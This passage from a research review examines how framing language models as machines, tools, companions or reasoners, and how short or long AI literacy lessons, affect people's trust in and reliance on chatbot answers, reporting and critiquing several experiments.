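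A much larger experiment found that showing people an AI's reasoning can make them defer to it when they know better. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some saw no reasoning, some saw one line of argument, and some saw three that all led to the same recommendation. Participants earned money for each correct decision, both initial and final.

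For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same information about education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for how well the candidate's personality suited the job, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. This score was the most important of the three factors, and the researchers designed the task so that people who used the score would be more accurate than the AI.

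| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| With the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Everyone became more accurate once they had the personality score, but accuracy rose less for those who saw extensive reasoning (15.0 percentage points) than for those who saw none (18.2). The reasoning made people more likely to agree with the AI when they had the most reason to overrule it. Before that, when people and the AI had the same information, the extra agreement slightly improved accuracy because the AI was more accurate than they were. Extensive reasoning had no clear effect beyond that of brief reasoning, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that the length of explanations did have an effect.

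The percentages include many decisions on which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, so the effect on disagreements was probably larger than the table suggests. The hiring task was also artificial, because the researchers generated the correct decisions from a formula. An experienced manager might give more weight to what they know about a candidate.

Neither of the last two experiments tested the effect of calling a model a reasoner. In the hiring experiment, people who saw no reasoning still saw the message "AI is thinking", so all three groups had the same cue that the system could reason. Palod and colleagues varied the text that came with an answer, but did not give their groups different accounts of what a language model is. Users can check displayed reasoning, and it may have helped them a little in the exam experiment. Being told only that a model reasons gives them nothing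 to check, so any effect on reliance probably comes from a change in their general opinion of the model, which would tend to make them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

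## Does describing a model as a machine, tool or companion change reliance?

If a description changes people's general opinion of a model, people who hear different descriptions should accept its answers at different rates. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this with their three videos, one for each of Dennett's stances. The videos clearly changed what people believed about language models, but had much less effect on which answers people accepted.

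### Three videos about the same technology

The three videos were each less than five minutes long and had the same narrator, similar graphics and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text. The machine video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next". In its example, "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", the words "favorite" and "summer" make "beach" a likely next word.

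The tool video listed uses such as writing poems and analysing health records. It also gave tips, such as making requests specific and asking again if the result disappoints. The companion video showed the model as a robot instead of a box. It compared using a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you" and called language models "social and intelligent beings".

None of the videos warned that language models make things up. Viewers of the machine video had to work out for themselves that a program choosing likely words might state something false. The experiment therefore tests the next-word explanation without the warning that a teacher might add. It tests the reasoning-agent explanation less directly, because the companion video was mostly about empathy and friendship, not solving problems.

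### What the videos did to beliefs

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to American adults who had no programming experience and knew little about AI. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined. Its ratings were about half a point higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but no higher for bodily ones. The video had mentioned only five of the 40 capacities, and the overall difference remained when the researchers left those five out, so people were drawing their own conclusions beyond what the video said.

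The machine video did not detectably lower these ratings compared with no video. It made people feel more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). This is discouraging for anyone who explains next-word prediction to make people warier. People who saw any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities than people who saw none. The videos gave conflicting pictures of what a language model is, so at least some of this added confidence was undeserved.

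Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. The video that made models seem most intelligent did not make people trust them most. A possible reason, offered in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), is that trust in AI seems to depend less on social warmth than on whether the system seems coherent. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, five days of friendly conversation with a chatbot likewise made people see AI as more empathetic than five days of journaling did (68 against 52), but trust was almost the same (3.30 against 3.25).

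### What the videos did to answers

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues recruited another 604 people and found that the companion video had the same effect on beliefs. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went into space first. The task was borrowed from Kim and colleagues. Each question came with a response of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained internal contradictions.

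The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which a participant's answer matched Theta's. It was 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. These differences were not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

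Participants did not answer before seeing Theta's response, so some of this agreement probably reflects views they already held. They agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. This gives a d-prime of −0.29, which means they did worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The pool had only twelve questions, so this result depends heavily on which questions were chosen.

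Several of the questions have surprising answers. For example, more people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than have walked on the moon, and gorillas have about as many hairs per square inch as humans. So Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. People were more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong, and spent about eight seconds longer on a question when Theta was right. Overall, they got about 45% of the questions right, but would have got 50% by always agreeing with Theta.

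This was a hard test for any simplified explanation, because knowing that a model predicts the next word doesn't help people judge how hairy gorillas are. The explanation might have helped with obscure references or slight variations on common problems, but the task included neither.

### Noticing contradictions

However, participants could notice that an answer contradicted itself. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to put each contradiction in the middle of the text, where a careful reader would catch it but someone skimming might not. One response said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, then that tour companies offer dives.

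All groups accepted fewer of these answers, but the drop was larger after the machine video. The figures for the group without a video are calculated from the published regression.

| | Accepted consistent answers | Accepted self-contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 85% | 62% |
| No video | 84% | 65% |
| Machine video | 87% | 57% |

The effect of a contradiction depended on which video, if any, people had seen, which statisticians call an interaction. A contradiction cut the odds of agreeing with Theta by a factor of about 2.9 among people who saw no video, and about 5.2 among people who saw the machine video. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, and the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

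Chen and colleagues suggest that the machine video may have made people more sceptical. "More selective" seems a better description, since these viewers accepted at least as many consistent answers as everyone else, which is also why their overall rate of agreement hardly changed. Perhaps hearing that a model generates one word at a time made it easier to imagine that one sentence could conflict with the next.

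But this selectivity could not be expected to improve people's scores. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, as were half of the consistent ones, so people could not use a contradiction to judge whether Theta's conclusion was right. A wrong answer about Port Royal, for example, stated that diving there was impossible and then described it as a popular diving destination. A reader who noticed the conflict still had to guess which half to believe. Across all groups, people were right on 45% of questions whether or not Theta contradicted itself, even though they rejected far more of the self-contradictory answers. The extra rejections included about as many right answers as wrong ones.

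The machine video made people better at detecting contradictions, but the published analysis doesn't show whether it made them better at detecting errors. The video could still have done so if its viewers rejected mainly the self-contradictory answers that were wrong. The main statistical model let the effect of a contradiction vary between videos but assumed that the effect of correctness was the same for all of them, because the researchers didn't expect participants to know the answers. The appendix reports accuracy separately for right and wrong answers and for consistent and inconsistent ones, but not for each video.

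Outside the experiment, contradictions are probably more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so noticing them should help somewhat, depending on how often they occur. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and contradicts itself in 40 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. If the machine video reduced acceptance of self-contradictory answers from 65% to 57%, its viewers would reject about three more right answers and five more wrong ones. A viewer who could answer half of those eight questions alone would gain about one correct answer per 1,000 questions. The benefit would be larger for a model that contradicted itself more often, or for long answers, which have more room for contradictions.

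### Telling people what a chatbot wants

A single sentence can also change how people see a chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a chatbot for up to half an hour and judge whether it would be a good mental health companion for a friend. Before the conversation, they told some participants that the chatbot cared about its users, others that it was manipulative, and a third group that it had no motives. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What*, the third group was told that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program, which is close to the next-word explanation.

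About half the people in each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In the table, the share of people who believed what they had been told comes from MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, and the average trustworthiness ratings, out of 7, come from the study's supplementary data.

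| What people were told | Believed it | Trust in GPT-3 | Trust in ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is caring | 88% | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 79% | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 44% | 3.81 | 2.02 |

The 44% is uncertain because Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that only 24% of the people warned about manipulation saw the chatbot as malicious. Axios describes only the GPT-3 chatbot, so the two outlets may be counting different groups. By either figure, most people who heard the warning did not end up believing it, although the warned group still trusted GPT-3 less on average than the other groups did.

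With GPT-3, people who had heard that the chatbot was caring also rated its mental health advice higher. With ELIZA, the descriptions made no significant difference to trust. Scientific American takes the difference to mean that a more complex AI reflects its user's expectations more. A simpler explanation is that ELIZA was too bad for expectations to matter. People strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense (between 6.1 and 6.6 out of 7), and nearly all of its ratings were close to the bottom of the scale. A description probably has more influence when the evidence the user sees is ambiguous.

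People trusted the model more after the caring description than after the text-completion one, while Chen and colleagues' companion video did not raise trust. The results may differ because people were judging different things. Caring about the user is part of being a good mental health companion, but it has little to do with knowing which animal went into space first. The experiments also had different comparison groups. Everyone in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment heard a description, so we can't tell whether the caring one raised trust or the text-completion one lowered it.

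Pataranutaporn told MIT News that describing an AI changes people's behaviour as well as their mental model, which in turn changes the AI's replies. The evidence is the tone of the conversations, which the researchers scored with software. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies became more negative over time. Among those who thought it was caring, the users' own messages did not become detectably more positive. The supplementary data group these conversations by what people believed afterwards, not by what the researchers had told them, so some people may have decided the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation was going badly.

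Tone is also not a measure of reliance. Participants rated the advice and said whether they would recommend the chatbot, but the researchers did not test whether participants followed good advice more often than bad. A warmer conversation might be valuable in itself to someone seeking mental health support, but it could also make bad advice more persuasive.

### Toddlers, professionals and probabilistic automation

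People's expectations can affect their judgement in opposite directions. They may see what they expect to see, which psychologists call assimilation, or they may judge a system by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations, called contrast. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions using a travel-booking chatbot that was secretly operated by people. The operators did not know how the researchers had described the chatbot to each customer.

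The researchers told participants that the chatbot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. They chose these metaphors to combine high or low competence with high or low warmth. Participants then used the chatbot to plan a holiday. Other people only read a description and said whether they would try the service. Ratings in the table are out of 5.

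| | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before trying it | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after trying it | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it, from a description alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |

High expectations attracted people to the chatbot but then led them to judge it less favourably, as contrast predicts. A modest description may therefore not always make people cautious. Someone who hears that a model is only a parrot may avoid it, or may try it, be impressed by a fluent answer and trust it more than they otherwise would have. Khadpe and colleagues did not test that possibility, and their chatbot performed as well as a trained person. If it had performed worse, a modest description might have seemed accurate.

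A software analysis found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used with the different metaphors. But people given a warm metaphor wrote more (101 words on average, against 82) and spent about four minutes longer with the chatbot, so they seem to have explored more. Khadpe and colleagues' summary, that expectations changed but behaviour did not, is therefore slightly too strong. The experiment did not include any planted errors, so we don't know whether these people were also readier to accept poor suggestions.

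Changing only the wording of a description seems to matter less than offering people a vivid metaphor. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two short descriptions of each of 16 fictitious products, including a language tutor, a trading adviser and a skin-checking app. One description used human-like language, with verbs such as "know" or "decide", and the other avoided it. The researchers call such products "probabilistic automation" because they consider "AI" poorly defined.

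The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one of them described in human-like terms, and chose which they would trust more for their own use or which would give better output. They chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time on both questions, and the difference from an even split could easily be due to chance.

Some products were exceptions. In the first of two studies, people favoured recommendation systems and personal assistants described as thinking or knowing. When asked which version they would trust for themselves, they chose that one 56.5% of the time. In the second study, the researchers used this kind of language for tutors and shopping apps instead, and the preference disappeared. People still preferred human-like wording for personal assistants, which were now described as acting independently. So the preference seems to have depended more on the product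 than on the type of language.

A forced choice between two products is also a poor measure of how much people trust either one. Many participants said they distrusted both and had picked the one that would do less harm if it failed. One said they would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't depend on whether a description says the vehicle "decides" or "calculates".

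### Why beliefs move more than behaviour

Chen and colleagues' data suggest that the experiment detected a change in belief but not in behaviour partly because the expected change in behaviour was too small to detect. Participants who credited language models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, and each additional point on the seven-point scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreement. The companion video had raised these ratings by about half a point in the first study. Even if the belief fully caused the behaviour, that increase would raise agreement only from about 75.5% to 77%. The companion group did agree with Theta about one and a half percentage points more often than the average of the other groups, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

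Colombatto and colleagues' findings raised the possibility that beliefs about intelligence and beliefs about emotion have effects that cancel each other out. Chen and colleagues' results give this less support, because ratings of emotional capacities did not significantly predict agreement in either direction.

Theta's visible contradictions affected people's agreement with its answers more than the videos did. The contradictions lowered agreement by 23 percentage points, while the largest difference between any two videos was about two points. Using Theta also seems to have weakened the videos' effect on beliefs. Among people who saw the companion video, those who had not yet answered the questions rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.83, while those who had answered them rated them at 5.41. For the tool video, the corresponding ratings were 5.33 and 4.79. Half of Theta's answers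 contradicted themselves, so it made language models look unusually bad. Using a better model might have supported the companion video's description of intelligence.

People may also change their minds about a model but still have no better way to answer the question. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants presumably didn't know when cockroaches first went into space, so if they rejected Theta's answer, they could only guess. A description of the model might make people at home more likely to look up the answer, but the experiment didn't let participants do that.

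Descriptions may have more influence on decisions people make before they see any answers, such as whether to use a model. In a study by Khadpe and colleagues, people with nothing else to judge a chatbot by were about twice as willing to try it when it was described with a metaphor that suggested competence. Thomas Kosch, who studies how people interact with AI, told Axios that his research shows people take more risks when they merely believe an AI is supporting them. He suggested that a driver who believed this might become more careless.

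## Does teaching people how a model works help them catch its errors?

Chen and colleagues' machine video explained next-word prediction but did not warn about errors. A teacher can also explain why models fail, show examples of failures and have people practise on a real system. Several research teams have given people such lessons and then observed how they used an AI's output. The results range from a modest benefit to apparent harm.

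### Reasons for optimism

People who understand a machine often operate it better, which is the main reason to expect that teaching people how a language model works will help. Rismani and colleagues cite decades of research on aircraft, medical devices and vehicles, including work on drivers and adaptive cruise control. They also cite an experiment by Kulesza and others in which listeners who learned how a music recommender worked formed a more accurate picture of it and were more satisfied with its choices.

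Neither case is very close to a chatbot. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, so a driver who knows this can predict what it will do when that car turns off the road. Someone who knows that ChatGPT predicts words can't work out from that what it will do with a particular sum. Music differs in another way, because listeners can tell whether they like a song without understanding the recommender, though understanding it might help them get better songs.

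In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) describe a study by Jacobs and others of clinicians who received treatment recommendations from an AI. Those who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the recommended treatment as those who were "extremely familiar". But clinicians who know about machine learning probably differ from the rest in other ways that could explain the gap, and the recommended treatment may have been the right one.

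Two experiments with short texts tested teaching more directly. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance by cautioning people that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text. The second result is more encouraging, because greater wariness alone would not have reduced both. Puppart and Aru note that people may trust the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments differently from a language model, which limits both results. Chiang and Yin's text also covered when a system fails, which is more directly useful than knowing how it works.

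### Cover letters with planted mistakes

Rismani and colleagues tested whether structural understanding helps people who write with a language model. They recruited 48 people who used English every day and had written cover letters, but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each person had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed the Tab key, an assistant based on GPT-3.5 offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammatical mistake.

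Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also covered how the assistant worked. The longer video explained that a language model proposes likely continuations, that the software filters them, and that different opening sentences lead to different suggestions. Its viewers did better on questions about these points.

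These viewers' letters contained more errors per word, as counted by the checking program Grammarly, although the researchers had expected fewer. The difference was moderately large (d = 0.67). The viewers also accepted more of the suggestions with planted mistakes, relative to the length of their letters. They rated the assistant as easier to use, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of ratings compared.

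There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked, and 22% of those accepted by people who hadn't. The analysis of accepted mistakes in the main experiment was exploratory, and one of its two measures was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The researchers also used a one-sided test for the errors in the letters, even though the difference went against their prediction. They should have used a two-sided test, which would still give a p-value of about 0.025.

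Native speakers were also unevenly split, making up 67% of the people who saw the short video and 42% of those who saw the long one. People writing in a second language may miss more mistakes. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that native language explained the difference in accepted mistakes, but with 48 people they could have detected only a large effect.

Even if the result is real, it doesn't show that understanding the assistant made people overlook its mistakes. All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained errors. In interviews, they said they chose suggestions whose style suited them and whose content followed from what they had already written. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions about equally often, and the researchers who rated the letters found no significant difference in relevance, clarity or tone. A writer with 20 minutes to finish a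 letter might reasonably put content ahead of spelling.

The planted mistakes were also unlike the errors that language models usually make. Knowing that a model predicts the next word would lead people to expect fluent prose with invented details, so those who understood the longer video had, if anything, less reason to look for bad grammar. Hearing that the software filtered the suggestions may have made bad grammar seem even less likely. The experiment found no sign that understanding a model makes people more vigilant in general, but it didn't test whether that understanding helps them find the kinds of error it would lead them to expect.

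### Eight puzzles and a short text

Puppart and Aru tested 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools, using real mistakes by ChatGPT. All the students read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its uses, and 19 of them, chosen at random, also read a lesson. It explained next-word prediction with the example of completing "The dog is ___", and described ChatGPT as an extremely large statistical model that doesn't think as humans do. It also covered how to write prompts, where ChatGPT fails and how to check its output. Students given the lesson read for an average of 4.3 minutes, and the others for 0.9 minutes.

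The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong. For each puzzle, students could use that answer or choose from four other options. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
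| d-prime | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Over-reliance was 7 points lower among students who had the lesson, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under-reliance was higher, at 36.8% against 19.1%, and this difference was significant. Like the user in the worked example at the start, students who had the lesson were warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on these figures they were worse.

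The lesson probably lowered students' scores. On average, students who read it rejected 0.7 more right answers and 0.3 more wrong ones. After rejecting a wrong answer, students found the right one only 22 times out of 69, so those rejections helped only a little. Rejecting a right answer always lost them a point, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. Together, these effects would have lowered the average score by about 0.6 points out of eight. Outside the experiment, the loss per rejected right answer would be smaller, because some students would work out the same answer themselves.

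None of these figures is precise, because the study had so few students. The data are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise, so the paper's title is too strong in stating that the lesson does not reduce over-reliance. The rise in under-reliance could be as small as 2 points or as large as 33. Students rejected somewhat more wrong answers as well as more correct ones, and the experiment is too small to show that the two increases differ. The results therefore don't rule out that students developed a general aversion to ChatGPT, which Puppart and Aru doubt because it should have made students reject more wrong answers too.

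The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. The other group had no lesson, so this removed hurried readers from only one group. If anything, the exclusion should have made the lesson look more effective.

The lesson's content may explain why it didn't help. It warned that ChatGPT can fail at simple math and logic problems, but all eight puzzles were of that kind, so the warning applied equally to the four right answers and the four wrong ones. The lesson also included ways of checking answers, such as asking the same question several times or asking for step-by-step reasoning, but students saw only screenshots and couldn't ask ChatGPT anything. They could check the working shown in the screenshots, but they didn't need the lesson to do that.

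Students may also have already known that ChatGPT makes mistakes, as most adults in Eom and colleagues' survey did. Students who read the lesson reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations.

The lesson didn't make students take longer over their decisions, and it isn't clear that taking longer would have helped. Students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru interpret as a benefit of slow thinking. But students who took longer over the right answers also accepted fewer of those.

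Other ways of discouraging over-reliance can have the same drawback. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several interventions for users of language models, and some that reduced over-reliance also increased under-reliance.

### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) report on a much longer lesson, a two-hour workshop for French pupils mostly aged 13 to 15. It explained how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluency is a poor reason to accept them. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or asked another question.

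Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually one running GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's reply, could ask further questions, and wrote an answer in their own words. The table compares 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who hadn't.

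| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted fewer poor prompts, while the small difference for good prompts could be due to chance. The workshop may have helped pupils tell good prompts from poor ones, but the direct test of this was inconclusive. It used d-prime, applied to prompts instead of answers, which was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it (p = 0.15). The effect on follow-up questions was much clearer. Among pupils who started with a poor prompt, the workshop roughly doubled how often they asked a follow-up question.

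The workshop also seems to have taught pupils what to do after rejecting a prompt. On average, pupils who hadn't attended scored 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it, while those who had attended scored 1.6 points higher. Rejecting something helps only if it leads to something better, and the Estonian students, working from screenshots, had little chance of that.

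Pupils who had attended the workshop were more influenced by the quality of the prompt when they judged the chatbot's replies. Clerc and colleagues count this as more accurate judgement, because they had checked that better prompts tended to produce better replies. But they didn't collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they couldn't tell whether a pupil had judged a particular reply correctly. The faults in the replies were also mostly missing or generic content, and neither the workshop nor the tests covered checking facts against outside sources. The results are therefore only weak evidence of whether pupils would catch a confident false statement.

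The comparison between the groups is weaker than in a randomized experiment because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and nobody measured the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 pupils from the whole sample didn't finish all six problems. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average. The analysis accounted for each pupil answering several problems, but apparently not for pupils in the same class sharing teachers and lessons. The final scores differed by only 1.1 points, about a third of the marks for one problem, so a modest difference between classes could explain the result.

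Before the test, pupils also answered questions about how familiar they were with ChatGPT and how much they trusted it. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with their scores (a correlation of 0.01), so a questionnaire could easily mislead a teacher who used it to judge whether a lesson had worked.

### Recent events and invented links

*I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, describes a lesson that did teach students to check facts. The lesson took two and a half hours of a summer course for high-school students in June 2025. The instructors explained that a model's training data stops at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so the model may make up answers about later events. They also explained that a model picks likely next words, so it can produce a convincing title or link for an article that doesn't exist. The lesson also covered web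 search, flattery by chatbots and how to verify answers with other sources.

Nineteen students did two tasks before the lesson and similar ones afterwards. The first covered events too recent for the models' training data, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. The second required ten links to support one side of a debate. The link task is especially relevant because it tests the next-word explanation on an error the explanation predicts well.

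| Number of students (of 19) who... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned or described the knowledge cutoff | 1 | 16 |
| Accepted an unchecked answer about recent events | 9 | 1 |
| Described how picking likely words can lead to invention | 3 | 18 |
| Submitted a link that didn't exist | 7 | 4 |

The students learned both explanations, but their behaviour changed much more on the first task than on the second. Four students stopped submitting non-existent links and one started, which could easily be chance. Of the four students who still submitted such links after the lesson, three had just checked their answers about recent events, so they knew how to check but didn't check the links.

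Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. After the first round of questions about recent events, the instructors went over the correct answers, so students who had trusted the model found out that its answers had been wrong. One student who had switched to Google wrote afterwards, "Last time, LLM lied to me". But nobody told the students which of their links were broken. Checking ten links is also tedious, whereas looking up a recent event takes little more effort than asking a chatbot.

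Feedback may therefore have helped more than the explanation of the knowledge cutoff. Before the lesson, 11 of the 18 students who hadn't mentioned the cutoff checked the model's answers or used another source, while the one student who had mentioned it did neither. The wording of the model's answers also seemed to matter. When students asked the model directly, they checked 3 of the 16 answers that simply stated a fact, but 6 of the 10 that hinted at the model's limits or recommended checking.

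The improvement on recent events was large, but there was no comparison group. The second round had two questions instead of four, so a perfect score was easier. It also came straight after a long lesson on made-up answers, when students could guess what the questions were for. It is unknown whether they were still checking a month later.

### Practice at finding mistakes

Practice with feedback doesn't always improve judgement. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested it with 234 people and a text classifier, not a chatbot. The classifier labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake and highlighted the words that had most influenced each label. Some participants first practised on eight reviews, four of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. They corrected misleading highlights and said whether they thought each label was right. The software then showed them whether each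 label was correct and which highlights they had missed.

After the practice, people relied on the program less but no more appropriately, although the researchers had hoped they would learn when to trust it. The researchers suggest that people who saw the program's weaknesses early underestimated it. Seeing four wrong verdicts in eight reviews gives people good reason to doubt a program in general, but it may not help them see how the wrong verdicts differ from the right ones. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who got feedback on a chatbot's past answers learned how much to trust it but not which answers to trust.

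The French pupils learned to improve a prompt or ask another question, which can produce a better answer even for someone who can't tell exactly what was wrong with the first one, while people who practised on hotel reviews could only decide whether to agree with a verdict.

### Comparing the lessons

The table sets out the four experiments on language models side by side.

| | Extra teaching | Practice | Poor material in the test | Main result |
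|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | 5 minutes of video | Both groups tried the assistant | 2 in 5 suggestions | More errors in letters |
| Puppart and Aru | 3.4 minutes of reading | None | Half of the answers | More right answers rejected |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Judging answers, revising prompts | Half of the prompts | More follow-up questions, slightly higher scores |
| Li and colleagues | 2.5 hours | Both tasks beforehand, with feedback on one | Questions chosen to cause errors | Much more checking of facts, slightly more of links |

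Long lessons with practice may succeed where short explanations fail. The two long lessons had better results, but unlike the two short ones, they were not tested in randomized experiments. Some of their apparent benefit may therefore come from differences between classes or from doing a task twice.

The experiments also measured different things. In the two with long lessons, students could ask another question or search the web, and much of the measured improvement was that they did so more often. The Estonian students could only accept or reject an answer, so the lesson could only make them more doubtful. A lesson that leads people to look things up might do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second. The first kind is closer to everyday chatbot use, since most people who doubt an answer can check it if they are willing to take the time.

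All four tests contained a lot of faulty material, so suspicion looks more useful in them than it would with a better model. Yet the Estonian lesson seems to have done harm even though half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of explaining how a model works. The cover-letter experiment comes closest, because both groups learned to use the assistant and only one learned how it works. But that group's video was five minutes longer and also gave examples of how different openings and instructions change the suggestions, which is practical advice as much as theory. The Estonian text explained next-word prediction in three short paragraphs, then covered prompts, failures and checking over several pages. The workshop and the summer lesson mixed explanation, warnings and practice throughout.

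Researchers could separate these ingredients by randomly assigning people to lessons of equal length. One group would learn how a model produces text, another would learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong and how to check them, and a third would learn both. If the second group caught as many errors as the third without rejecting more right answers, the explanation of next-word prediction would have added nothing. It might still help on tasks that the list of failures didn't cover, since people who know why a model invents references could work out that it might also invent court cases or product codes. The test would therefore have to include some errors that none of the lessons had mentioned.

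## Why can an explanation raise confidence without improving judgement?

Viewers in Chen and colleagues' study became more confident in their ratings of language models whichever video they saw, and participants in Rismani and colleagues' study left more errors in their letters after learning how the writing assistant worked. Becoming more confident in every answer doesn't help someone tell which ones are wrong. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why an explanation might raise confidence without improving judgement. Much of their evidence comes from experiments on zips, diet apps and apartment prices, and not all of it applies equally well to language models.

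### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described people's tendency to overrate how well they understand how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote step-by-step explanations, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge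 of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they want instructions, not an account of radio waves. A regular chatbot user could similarly mistake knowing how to use the chatbot well for knowing how its parts produce its answers.

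A short explanation may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews research suggesting that people who watch explainer videos are particularly prone to overestimate what they have understood, partly because they assume that understanding something at one level means understanding it at a deeper one. Explaining chatbots as next-word predictors makes this mistake easy. Someone who has learned that a chatbot repeatedly picks a likely word knows what happens at each step, but not how the model works out which words are likely, which is the part of the process that makes an answer right or wrong.

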